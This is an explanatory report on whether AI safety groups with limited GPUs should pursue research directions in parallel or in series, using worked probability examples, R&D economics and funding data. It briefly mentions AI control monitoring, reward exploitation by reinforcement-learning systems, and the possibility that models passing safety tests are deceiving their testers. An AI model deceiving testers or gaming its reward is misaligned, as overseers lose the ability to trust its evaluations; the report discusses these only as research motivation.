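# Parallel or Sequential Research Bets in AI Safety When Compute Is Limited

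## The choice and a worked example

AI safety research looks for ways to build and run artificial intelligence so that it does not cause serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system pursues something nobody intended. Much of this research consists of experiments that run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and operate AI models, and a research group seldom has enough of them for everything it would like to try. A group with several promising lines of work can divide its GPUs among them and run them side by side, put all the GPUs on one line at a time, or give many lines a small trial and then concentrate on the few that do best. The choice affects how soon the group gets a usable result, how much computing it takes, and how likely the group is to have one by a given date.

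A research direction, in what follows, is a line of work with its own assumptions about how people can make AI systems safe. Three examples come from Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems by staff of the company that develops the Claude models:

- Interpretability: decoding what a trained model computes internally, to learn why it produces the outputs it does.
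- Scalable oversight: finding ways to supervise AI systems that still work when the systems are more capable than their supervisors.
- AI control: surrounding a model with safeguards, such as a second model that monitors it, so that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

The assumptions belong in the definition because a direction can fail if one of them is false, however many GPUs it gets. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, has an entry for steering, which means altering a model's internal representations while it runs without changing its trained weights. The entry's assumptions include that a model cannot easily deceive people at the first attempt and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. If either is false, more experiments will not make steering work, and any other direction that rests on the same assumption may also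 fail. The example below ignores that last possibility and treats the directions as independent.

Research directions use compute mainly to train and run models, and the amounts differ enormously. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of interpretability tools for models of up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), involved training more than 1 trillion parameters in total and storing about 110 petabytes of data. By contrast, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes AI agents that worked for a cumulative 800 hours on how a stronger model can learn well from a weaker teacher, a scalable-oversight problem. The stronger model had only 4 billion parameters, and tokens and training together cost about $18,000. Some safety work needs hardly any GPUs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists the fields the institute wants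 to fund roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and a mathematician at the theoretical end barely competes for the cluster. The choice between running directions in parallel or in series is therefore a problem for those towards the empirical end.

Economists studied the same choice in weapons and aircraft development around 1960. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, recalls that he and Merton Peck defined a parallel strategy in 1962 as pursuing two or more approaches to a problem at once so that one succeeds as early as possible. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, add a stopping point, which comes when the manager can make a clear choice among the approaches. For a group with a compute budget, meaning a fixed number of GPUs each month, working in parallel means splitting the budget among several research directions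 at once. Working in series means giving the whole budget to one direction until it succeeds or the group drops it, then starting the next.

### Case A: every direction can use the whole budget

The numbers in this example are invented for this report. A group has 100 GPUs and four research directions. Each direction has a 30% chance of working and needs 300 GPU-months (one GPU running for 300 months, or 100 GPUs for three) before anyone can tell whether it has worked.

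If *n* independent directions each succeed with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With four directions and *p* = 0.3, the chance that all fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24, which leaves a 76% chance of at least one success. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, built his analysis on this formula and explicitly assumed that every approach has equal odds, that no approach influences another, and that the project needs only one success. He also gave every approach the same cost and duration.

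Suppose first that each direction can make full use of all 100 GPUs, so it takes 3 months with the whole budget or 12 months with a quarter of it. Running the four directions in series gives results at months 3, 6, 9 and 12, while running them in parallel gives all the results at month 12. Both plans use the same total compute and have the same 76% chance of at least one success by month 12. But by month 9 the series plan has a 66% chance of a success, while the parallel plan has no results yet.

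The series plan can also stop early. The second direction runs only if the first fails (a 70% chance), the third only if the first two fail (49%), and the fourth only if the first three fail (34%). The series plan is therefore expected to use 300 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343), or about 760 GPU-months. The parallel plan uses 1,200 because its results arrive too late to cancel any of the directions.

The advantage of working sequentially does not depend on the four directions being the same size. Suppose they need 100, 200, 400 and 500 GPU-months, which again total 1,200. Taken shortest first, they finish at months 1, 3, 7 and 12. If the group instead splits the GPUs equally among the unfinished directions, the first three finish later, at months 4, 7 and 11, and the last still finishes at month 12.

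The odds don't have to be equal either. In 1966, Scherer advised scheduling the approach with the best odds first. With odds of 50%, 30%, 20% and 14%, the overall chance is still 76%, and best-first order lowers expected use to about 640 GPU-months. A group that misjudged the odds and tried the four in reverse order would use about 910 on average, still well short of 1,200.

The example assumes that a direction yields no information until it has used its full 300 GPU-months. That assumption is questionable, because real projects usually give some hint earlier, and staged allocation tries to use those hints.

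### Case B: every direction saturates at 25 GPUs

Now suppose a direction can use at most 25 GPUs at once, perhaps because the next experiment depends on the result of the last one, or because a researcher has to read the output before deciding what to run next. This limit is the direction's saturation level, beyond which more compute doesn't produce results sooner.

Each direction now takes 12 months whether it has 25 GPUs or 100. Running all four in parallel uses all 100 GPUs and finishes at month 12, as before. Running them one at a time takes 48 months and leaves 75 GPUs idle throughout.

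| Chance of at least one success by | Case A, series | Case A, parallel | Case B, series | Case B, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Month 6 | 51% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Month 9 | 66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Month 12 | 76% | 76% | 30% | 76% |
| Month 24 | 76% | 76% | 51% | 76% |
| Month 36 | 76% | 76% | 66% | 76% |
| Month 48 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Running the bets in series still uses fewer GPU-months in Case B, about 760 on average, because the group can stop at the first success. This is a saving if another team can use the idle chips. But if the group owns the chips or has paid for them in advance, it holds 100 GPUs for about 30 months on average, or about 3,040 GPU-months of capacity, and uses only about 760.

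When directions saturate, the best number to run in parallel is the budget divided by the saturation level. Beyond that number, the reasoning in Case A applies again. With a saturation level of 50 GPUs, the group does best to run two directions for 6 months and then, if both have failed, the other two. That gives a 51% chance of a success by month 6 and 76% by month 12. Running all four at once would produce no results before month 12, and running them one at a time would take 24 months.

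### Between the two cases

A hard ceiling is a simplification, because each extra GPU usually helps somewhat less than the one before. Computer scientists have studied this as a scheduling problem, in which a cluster has to divide its servers among several jobs. *heSRPT* (Berg, Vesilo and Harchol-Balter, 2020) starts from the same two extremes. If jobs spread perfectly over any number of servers, the cluster behaves like one big server, and running one job at a time, shortest remaining first, gives the lowest average slowdown (a job's completion time divided by the time it would take with the cluster to itself). If extra servers barely help a job, an equal split is best by that measure.

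In between, the answer is an uneven mixture. Berg and colleagues take ten servers and two identical jobs whose speed grows with the square root of the number of servers. The optimum gives 75% of the servers to one job and 25% to the other, even though nothing distinguishes them. Using a simpler measure, average finishing time, I calculate that this beats an equal split by about 3% and running one job at a time by about 9%, so the choice makes only a modest difference in this example.

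Li, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Parallel Scheduling under Concave Speedup Functions*, show that the square-root family of speedup functions favours parallel work. In that family, a job's marginal speedup is infinite when it has no server capacity, so the best schedule must give every unfinished job some. When that marginal speedup is finite, which is more realistic, the best schedule often divides capacity unevenly among a few jobs while the rest wait.

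Suppose a direction's speed grows as the number of GPUs raised to some power, where 1 is Case A and lower powers mean faster-diminishing returns. In the four-direction example, the expected wait until the group has a success or runs out of directions is shorter in series than with an equal split as long as the power is above about 0.67. Berg and colleagues fitted powers of 0.89, 0.82 and 0.69 to three standard benchmark programs, all above that threshold, though the last only barely. A research direction that has to wait for people to think may well scale worse than these computer programs.

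The saturation level is also hard to pin down in practice because it changes over time. *BOA Constrictor* (2026), a paper on renting cloud GPUs, notes that a training job tends to use extra GPUs poorly early on and better later, so the right allocation shifts as the job proceeds. Another complication is that the scheduling results above assume job sizes are known. Berg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the sizes are unknown and follow an exponential distribution, so a job's age doesn't help predict how much work remains. An equal split is optimal in that case. They consider that assumption highly pessimistic for computing jobs. It seems less far-fetched for research, since few people can tell how much work remains before they reach a result.

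### What could justify running in parallel

A fixed compute budget by itself favours pursuing research directions one at a time. Parallel work could still be justified if a single direction can't make good use of all the compute, delay is harmful, the budget can grow, work in one direction informs the others, or more than one direction needs to succeed.

Whether parallel work saves time depends on the budget. In Scherer's 1966 model, each approach takes one period regardless of how many others are running, and the sponsor pays for as many as it starts. Ten approaches with a 20% chance of success each reach an 89% chance of at least one success after one period if they run together, or after ten periods if they run in series. Parallel work is faster there because spending per period rises tenfold. Case A doesn't allow that increase, so parallel work saves no time.

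A group that rents its GPUs may be closer to Scherer's position. In *How to Rent GPUs on a Budget*, Li, Berg and colleagues (2024) prove that a user who must keep to an average hourly budget, but can vary how much they rent from moment to moment, should never make a job wait. Starting a queued job at once makes it finish earlier for the same number of GPU-hours. In Case A, the group would rent 400 GPUs for 3 months instead of 100 for 12, and would have its 76% chance of success by month 3 for the same 1,200 GPU-months. But the model assumes that every job must eventually run, while the research group may not need all four directions. Starting them together gives up the expected saving of 440 GPU-months. Whether saving nine months justifies that extra compute depends on how much harm the delay would do.

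Scherer's 2011 paper counts learning as an argument for both approaches. Lessons from a finished project can improve the next one, which favors running projects in series, while projects under way at the same time can exchange ideas, which favors running them in parallel. In 1966 Scherer guessed that the first effect is probably larger.

Needing several successes weakens the case for working in series, mainly because it removes most of the compute saving. If the group in Case A wants two working directions, and continues until it has two or has tried all four, its expected use rises from 760 GPU-months to about 1,110, close to the 1,200 of the parallel plan. Results still arrive earlier in series, at months 3, 6, 9 and 12, so needing several successes does not make parallel work better when the budget is fixed and there is no saturation.

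## The argument for a portfolio of safety research directions

In the first section's worked example, every direction had known odds and succeeded or failed independently of the others. Nobody has such odds for AI safety research. Whether a direction works depends partly on what future AI systems will be like, and researchers disagree about that. The argument for a portfolio starts from this disagreement. If a field pursues directions that rest on different assumptions, at least one may still be useful when some of the assumptions turn out to be false.

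### Covering different assumptions

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) sorts safety research by its assumptions, including how closely future AI will resemble current AI. If a future general system uses algorithms like today's, many of its safety problems will probably be worse versions of problems that researchers can already study. For example, such a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) would probably find cleverer ways to exploit flaws in its reward. People who expect this resemblance tend to run experiments on existing systems, while those who doubt it tend to work on theory or look for different designs that would be safe. In 2017 Krakovna placed researchers in industry nearer the first view and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, nearer the second.

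Her other dimensions concern how to approach a problem. Researchers can specify what they want from a system or have it learn this from people, work at a more or less abstract level, and study a unified system or one made of separate parts that check each other. Some of these choices combine well. A designer might specify "breathable air" directly and leave a vague concept such as harm to a more abstract method. Air pollution then counts as a violation under both, so one can catch it if the other fails.

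Krakovna concluded that a direction is worthwhile if it helps cover the space of reasonable assumptions. She considered MIRI's research useful, although controversial, because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions. She also wanted grantmakers to keep bringing in people with different backgrounds, and suggested choosing by lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter.

The argument depends heavily on which assumptions count as "reasonable". Some assumptions are unexplored because almost everyone has good grounds to reject them, and coverage alone doesn't separate those from assumptions that people have overlooked. A portfolio can also cover only the possibilities that somebody has thought of. The algorithms Krakovna listed in 2017 were mostly varieties of reinforcement learning and did not include large language models, which are the subject of most of the research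 areas in the 2025 funding call described below. She warned readers to look out for unknown unknowns, but a map of known assumptions is little help in finding them.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Krakovna was writing about the whole field. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) applies the same idea inside one company, and divides the uncertainty by how difficult safety turns out to be:

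- Optimistic: existing techniques are largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which AI feedback guided by written principles replaces much of the human feedback. The main remaining risks are misuse and social disruption.
- Intermediate: advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
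- Pessimistic: nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

The company's plans depended on the scenario. In an intermediate scenario, it would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread these methods to other developers. In a pessimistic one, it would collect evidence that safety techniques cannot work and try to persuade the world's institutions to stop the development of dangerous systems. In an optimistic one, its safety research would matter less, and it might turn to helping policymakers.

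Anthropic aimed mainly at the intermediate scenarios, because research is most likely to change the outcome there, rather than dividing its effort by probability alone. This is sensible, since a very likely scenario can still deserve little research if things would go well in it anyway. The weight on a scenario should therefore combine its probability with how much difference the research would make.

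The scenarios are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic ones might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. If its work on scalable oversight succeeds in producing models that pass even very hard tests, the problem may have been easy, or the models may be deceiving their testers. The company called interpretability "a big, risky bet" and hoped it could distinguish these two cases, which seemed nearly impossible with other approaches.

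A group that works sequentially can save compute by stopping at its first success, but stopping is safe only if the group can recognise a success. If the first direction seems to have worked, the group may still need a second direction to check it, which reduces the compute saved.

Anthropic has kept much of this range. Its later list of open problems, the source of the first section's three examples, still includes interpretability and scalable oversight. It also includes AI control, which was not among the six research areas the company named in 2023. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a later essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but does not take this as proof of an optimistic scenario.

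Under the three-scenario plan, work that helps in one scenario can do harm in another. Anthropic argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, but acknowledged that such research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. The benefit could easily be worth that risk in an intermediate scenario, but probably isn't in a pessimistic one, where the only good outcome is that nobody builds such systems. A group choosing research directions to cover all three scenarios should therefore subtract from each direction's benefit the harm it might do in the scenarios it wasn't intended for.

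### Complex systems and mistakes of omission

Another argument for breadth comes from the study of complex systems, whose parts interact so much that examining them separately is misleading. On this view, a good outcome depends on several factors, such as a technical method that works, a cost low enough for developers to accept, and a careful culture in the organisation building the system. If these factors multiply, a very low value for one wastes the work on the others. Suppose there are four factors, each at 50%, so their product is about 6%. Raising one factor to 100% brings the product to 12.5%, while spreading the same improvement evenly over all four brings it to about 15%.

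Supporters of this view add that problems get harder to fix the longer people neglect them. They also point out that safety researchers concentrated on reinforcement learning and were late to study other parts of deep learning.

The multiplication argument is a good reason to work on different kinds of problem, but a weaker reason to split a compute budget among technical directions. Several of the factors, such as safety culture, need hardly any GPUs. And if either interpretability or scalable oversight would be enough by itself, the two are substitutes and their contributions don't multiply.

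A more recent version of the argument is based on the growth in funding. When money is scarce, the main danger is funding the wrong projects, but as it becomes plentiful, the greater danger is leaving out whole categories of work because evaluators don't know how to judge them. Funders should then make many bets that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, especially if transformative AI may arrive too soon for them to correct an omission.

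I find the last step doubtful. A nearer deadline also leaves less total compute to divide, which favours concentration, as in the example below. Growth in funding can offset this. If a group's monthly budget triples while the time available falls to a third, its total compute stays the same.

### Why a research portfolio differs from a financial one

Investors diversify mainly to reduce variance. Splitting money equally between two unrelated shares with the same expected return and the same variance keeps the expected return and halves the variance. A safety research group wants the highest chance of preventing a disaster. It has no particular use for lower variance, because several mediocre results do not average out into a solution.

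When one success is enough, the case for spreading compute across directions depends on diminishing returns. If each extra GPU-month raised a direction's chance of success by the same amount, however many it had already received, the group should put all its compute into the direction with the largest gain per GPU-month. Spreading helps when, for example, the tenth GPU-month in the best direction would raise the chance of success less than the first in another.

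A group that needs several complementary successes has to spend something on each, however small its budget. Anthropic's two aims in 2023, for example, were better techniques for making AI systems safe and better ways of finding out how safe they are. A developer with only the techniques can't tell whether they worked.

### Dividing compute among three scenarios

In this invented example, a group believes that one of three scenarios is true, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It has three research directions, each useful only in its own scenario. In that scenario, a direction that receives *x* units of compute succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−*x*). The first unit gives a 63% chance of success, the second adds 23 percentage points and the third adds 9, so returns diminish from the start.

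The group's overall chance of success is

0.5(1 − e^(−*x*₁)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−*x*₂)) + 0.2(1 − e^(−*x*₃)),

where the three amounts of compute add up to the budget. A little more compute in a direction raises this chance at a rate of *w*e^(−*x*), where *w* is the probability of its scenario. At the best split, the rate must be the same for every direction that receives any compute, because otherwise the group could gain by moving some from one to another. If λ is this common rate, each of those directions gets *x* = ln(*w*/λ), and the budget determines λ.

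With 3 units of compute, λ is about 0.114. The best split is about 1.48, 0.96 and 0.56 units, which gives a 66% chance of success. Putting all 3 units into the first direction gives 48%, and no amount of compute could bring that above 50%.

| Budget | Best split | Chance with best split | Chance with all in the first | Chance with equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 0.50 / 0 / 0 | 20% | 20% | 15% |
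| 1 unit | 0.76 / 0.24 / 0 | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| 3 units | 1.48 / 0.96 / 0.56 | 66% | 48% | 63% |
| 6 units | 2.48 / 1.96 / 1.56 | 87% | 50% | 86% |

A small budget should go entirely to the first direction. That direction's rate of gain starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.3, the second direction's starting rate, after it has received ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51 units. The third direction gets nothing until the rates of the other two have fallen to 0.2, its starting rate, which takes a total of about 1.32 units.

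The result changes if the group needs two complementary successes. Suppose it has 3 units of compute to divide between a safety technique and a method of checking it, and each succeeds independently with probability 1 − e^(−*x*) when given *x* units. An equal split gives a 60% chance that both succeed, while putting all 3 units into either one gives no chance.

The group in the example could use 1.48 units on the first direction, then turn to the second and the third, and have the same chance of success by the time the compute runs out. A group can therefore work through a portfolio in series, as long as it reaches every direction before the deadline. It needs a further reason to run them in parallel, such as a saturation level that stops one direction from using the whole budget. The example leaves out common-cause failure, in which one false assumption defeats several directions together.

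### The missing weights

Neither Krakovna nor Anthropic gives probabilities for the possibilities they want research to cover, so critics can fairly say that the argument supports diversification but doesn't establish how much work to do in each direction.

The example suggests that precise weights matter less than one might expect, at least when the budget is large. With 3 units, an equal split gives a 63% chance of success, only 3 points below the best split. A portfolio still has a fair chance when the weights are badly wrong. Suppose the scenario the group rated at 0.5 really has a probability of 0.2, and the one it rated at 0.2 has a probability of 0.5. The group's split of 1.48, 0.96 and 0.56 units then gives a 55% chance of success, while putting everything into its favourite gives 19%.

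Weights matter much more in deciding which directions to leave out. A fourth direction that helps only in a scenario with a 1% probability should get nothing until the total budget passes about 10 units. Krakovna's criterion might admit that direction at once, because the direction covers an assumption that the others don't. When the budget is limited, somebody has to decide which possibilities are too unlikely to work on, and the criterion gives no way to choose them.

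### How funders divide their money

Funders have to make such decisions, although they rarely express them as probabilities. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million through *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which listed 21 research areas in five clusters. It marked eight areas as favourites and three as areas where proposals would be held to a high standard. Four of the favourites were in the adversarial machine learning cluster, where one team tries to make a system safe and another tries to break it.

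One of the high-bar areas was entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Yet Open Philanthropy also wrote in the call that perhaps none of the approaches now under discussion will be sufficient for such systems. By Krakovna's criterion, new approaches should have been a priority because they cover the case in which everything else fails. The high bar is defensible if most proposals of this kind have very little chance of success, but that is a judgement about weights. Open Philanthropy also said its list was biased towards areas familiar to its evaluators, which gives some support to the worry about omission.

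The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spread a smaller sum over a wider range of disciplines. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards of its Alignment Project, which total £27 million, or an average of about £450,000 per project. The institute chose the 60 projects from more than 800 applications, and they range across mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. In one project, the nonprofit LawZero is building a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. In another, economists are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and what the systems should remember or forget. A third, at Stanford, is testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict.

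These projects share few assumptions. But AISI's reported criteria for assessing applications (relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability) apply to each proposal separately, and none directly measures what a proposal adds to the rest of the set. AISI also does not weight its list of priority areas. It warns readers not to treat the level of detail in each area as a sign of importance, since much of the variation reflects where it and its collaborators have worked so far.

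The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with cloud computing and API credits available for experiments. DIGIT, a news site, put the cloud credits at up to £5 million. The institute now considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants. It has also funded work that could help if alignment research fails. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting infrastructure and other systems society depends on.

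Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has recently made much larger bets. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. One grant of $160 million, nearly as much as the 2024 total, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, known for its work on AI control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

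Coefficient Giving also hedges against uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. One of its teams plans specifically for the next few years, while the others work by theme and hedge across timelines. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as its main constraint and encourages grantees to ask for larger compute budgets.

The field's portfolio depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, lists what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. By its rough figures, Coefficient Giving accounted for nearly three-quarters of the listed money in 2025 and will account for a little over half in 2026, mostly because Longview Philanthropy is expected to give $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation $250 million. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money appears twice. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $400 million,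 is also higher than the funder's own figure for its technical safety, security and field-building work. Still, when one organisation supplies more than half the philanthropic money, areas that its evaluators don't understand may well go unfunded.

It is also hard to tell from these totals how much compute goes to safety experiments. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy funded around $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, about 7% of the $168 million the funder reports for that year. The percentage is rough because the categories probably differ, but much of the rest evidently went to other things.

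### Spreading resources too thinly

The formula in the three-scenario example favours diversification because it makes the first unit of compute the most productive. This is often unrealistic, because a new direction needs people, software and access to suitable models before it can produce anything. Anthropic argued that some safety methods, including Constitutional AI, can only work on large models, so a small trial on a small model might reveal nothing.

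Suppose each direction in the example needs 1 unit of preparation before its chance of success starts to rise. With a budget of 3 units, putting everything into the first direction gives a 43% chance of success. The best split between two directions gives 33%, and preparing all three leaves nothing for research. A second direction is worth starting only when the budget reaches about 3.7 units, compared with 0.51 when no preparation is needed, and a third only at about 6.7.

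The objection is therefore right for a small group whose directions all take substantial resources to start. It is weaker when the resources needed differ as widely as they do for the experiments in the first section. A group whose main direction is resource-intensive could keep a much smaller one going with few additional resources.

Funders can also avoid spreading money too thinly by making fewer, larger grants, as Coefficient Giving has done. The *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, from Schmidt Sciences, offers both smaller and larger grants, with one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects of one to three years.

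### A portfolio for the field or for each laboratory

A field can be diversified even if each group works on only one direction. Suppose the 3 units in the example come from 30 groups with 0.1 units each. If 15 groups work on the first direction, 10 on the second and 5 on the third, the field has a 66% chance of success, practically the same as with the best split, and each group can specialise in what it does well.

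This works only if the groups take account of each other. If all 30 agree that the first scenario is the most likely and choose accordingly, the field's chance falls to 48%. A group that arrives when 2.9 units have gone into the first direction would add about eleven times as much to the field's chance by working on the second as by working on the first, even though it considers the second scenario less likely. Krakovna used the same reasoning to defend MIRI, whose research she valued because it differed from what everyone else was doing.

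A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* proposed a similar division of labour, writing that Anthropic was doing a great job on alignment and should continue, while everyone else should work on something else. The essay's author agreed that current investment was working for now. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, which argues for a grantmaking fund, reaches a related conclusion from AI companies' incentives. It argues that these companies favour research that suits their strengths, such as scalable oversight with current large models and certain kinds of interpretability, so outside funders can add most by supporting other methods.

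But a division of labour also requires that results reach the people who need them. Matuschak, in notes headed *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, complains that Anthropic never discusses how its actions would affect other laboratories, or whether they would pay attention to its safety research. If developers ignore each other's results, each has to cover the possibilities itself, and the field's overall portfolio offers little protection.

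Laboratories also cannot leave every research direction to others, because outsiders have limited access to models. Anthropic argued that effective interpretability and training research on large models requires developing the models internally, because access through an outside interface is not enough. If so, a small independent group should usually pick one direction that others neglect, while a company with a frontier model has reason to pursue several directions that outsiders cannot.

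## The argument for taking directions one at a time

A group with limited compute has three main reasons to give its whole budget to one research direction before starting the next. First, if an early direction succeeds, the group doesn't need to spend compute on the later ones. Second, the group can use what it learns from each direction to choose and design the next. Third, some experiments are uninformative below a certain size, so splitting the budget among four directions may leave all four experiments too small to be useful.

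### Nelson's fighter aircraft

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a RAND Corporation memorandum on US Air Force research policy, recommended parallel projects mainly when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. In 1961 Nelson published one of the best-known arguments for parallel work, a numerical example in which it looks both faster and cheaper than a single attempt. Scherer retells and criticises this example in his 2011 paper.

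The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several possible designs. It can only judge a design by building and flying a prototype, which costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design (Type I), which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor (Type II) and needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes, it finishes only one design, choosing a Type I if there is one.

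With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million, and the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months. A second prototype built at the same time adds $10 million but raises the chance of finding a Type I design from 40% to 64%. Even so, the expected cost falls to $88 million, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. A third prototype saves about four more months but raises the expected cost. If the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, as Nelson assumed, three prototypes are best.

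Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option of building prototypes in series. The Air Force could build one prototype, finish the design if it is a Type I, and otherwise shelve it and build another. Suppose it limits itself to three attempts and finishes the third design whatever its type. It always builds the first prototype, and has a 60% chance of building the second and a 36% chance of building the third, so prototypes cost 10 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36) = $19.6 million on average. Three attempts give a 78.4% chance of a Type I design, so finishing the aircraft costs an average of 0.784 × 50 + 0.216 × 100 = $60.8 million. The total is $80.4 million, less than the cost of any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months.

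| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two in parallel | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to two in series | $84.0 million | 62.8 months |
| Up to three in series | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Two prototypes in parallel cost $7.6 million more than the three-stage series but save 14.9 months, so they are the better choice if a month of delay costs more than about $0.51 million (7.6 ÷ 14.9). Nelson put the cost of a month's delay at $1 million, so parallel work is still better on his assumptions. Scherer showed a trade-off between time and money that Nelson's comparison of one prototype with two had hidden, but he did not show that series work is better in general.

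As a compromise, the Air Force could build prototypes two at a time until it finds a Type I design. The same arithmetic gives this plan an expected cost of about $81.3 million and an expected time of 51.3 months, which is almost as cheap as the three-stage series and almost as fast as a single pair. But this plan, like Nelson's, works only if the Air Force can pay for a second prototype without slowing the first.

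### When the second prototype slows the first

A research group with a fixed number of GPUs cannot do that. Suppose the Air Force had one workshop, and two prototypes built side by side took 40 months instead of 20. Building two in parallel would still cost $88 million, but the expected time would rise from 50.8 to 70.8 months. Both series plans in the table would then be cheaper and faster than this, so no price of delay would justify building the pair. Building pairs until one succeeds would take 82.5 months on average.

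This result depends on one prototype being able to use the whole workshop. If each can use only half, the second doesn't slow the first, and Nelson's original figures hold. Saturation likewise favoured parallel work in the first section.

### Which direction to try first

A group that takes research directions one at a time has to choose their order. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found the best order for a searcher who faces several options with unknown rewards. The searcher knows how likely each possible reward is, pays to learn what an option offers, and can stop at any time. Only the best reward found counts.

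Weitzman gave each option a reservation value, *z*. If an option costs *c* to test and has an unknown reward *x*, its reservation value solves

*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)],

where E means the average over the possible rewards. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the option would improve on a reward of *z* that the searcher already had. Someone holding exactly *z* would therefore be indifferent between stopping and paying for the test. The best policy is to test options in descending order of *z*, and to stop when the best result in hand exceeds every remaining *z*. Each *z* depends only on its own option, so the searcher never has to compare whole sequences. If rewards lose value with time, slower tests get a lower *z*.

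Suppose two options each cost 1 to test. The safe option has a 50% chance of a reward of 10, and the long shot has a 10% chance of a reward of 40. For the safe option, 1 = 0.5 × (10 − *z*), so *z* = 8. For the long shot, 1 = 0.1 × (40 − *z*), so *z* = 30. The long shot should go first because its *z* is higher, even though its expected net value is lower (3 versus 4).

The searcher should test the long shot first because a success there ends the search. If the safe option goes first and yields 10, the long shot is still worth testing, because it adds 3 on average and costs 1, so the searcher always runs both tests. Starting with the long shot gives a 10% chance of skipping the second test, which raises the expected net value of the search from 6.5 to 6.6. Running both tests at once also gives 6.5, so in this small example the wrong order loses the entire gain from working in series. *Simultaneous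 Search* studies the general case in which someone must choose all the options together, using the example of a student applying to many colleges.

That gain is small, as it is in Weitzman's own example, where a firm can develop either or both of two production processes. The first is cheaper and quicker to develop, with a higher average reward, a better worst case and less variance. The firm should still start with the second, which has a 20% chance of a much larger saving, but doing so raises the expected value only from 55.9 to 56.3, less than 1%.

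Order can matter more when every success is worth the same amount, *R*. A direction with probability of success *p* then has *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*, so the group should start with the highest chance of success per unit of compute. Suppose one direction has a 40% chance and needs 400 GPU-months, while another has a 20% chance and needs 100. The group should try the second direction first, because that order uses 100 + 0.8 × 400 = 420 GPU-months on average, compared with 460 in the other order. The first section's advice to start with the best odds is the special case in which all directions need the same amount of compute.

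Weitzman warned that the rule fails when the searcher can test only some of the options, and that a binding deadline favours less risky ones. This is a serious limitation for AI safety, where a group may not know how long it has. In the example with rewards of 10 and 40, a searcher with time for only one test should choose the safe option. If the chance of having time for a second test is *q*, starting with the long shot is worth 3 + 3.6*q* and starting with the safe option is worth 4 + 2.5*q*, so the long shot should go first only if *q* is above about 91%. Unless a group expects to get through its whole list, it should start with whichever option would be most valuable alone.

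### Learning from one direction before choosing the next

The calculations so far assume that one direction's result doesn't change the odds of the others. If finishing one direction improves the next, taking them one at a time becomes more attractive. In the first section's four-direction example, suppose the group learns enough from each failure to raise the next direction's chance of success by 5 percentage points, so that the four chances are 30%, 35%, 40% and 45%. The chance of at least one success rises from 76% to 85%, and the expected compute falls slightly, from about 760 GPU-months to 730. The parallel plan gains nothing from these lessons because all its results arrive together.

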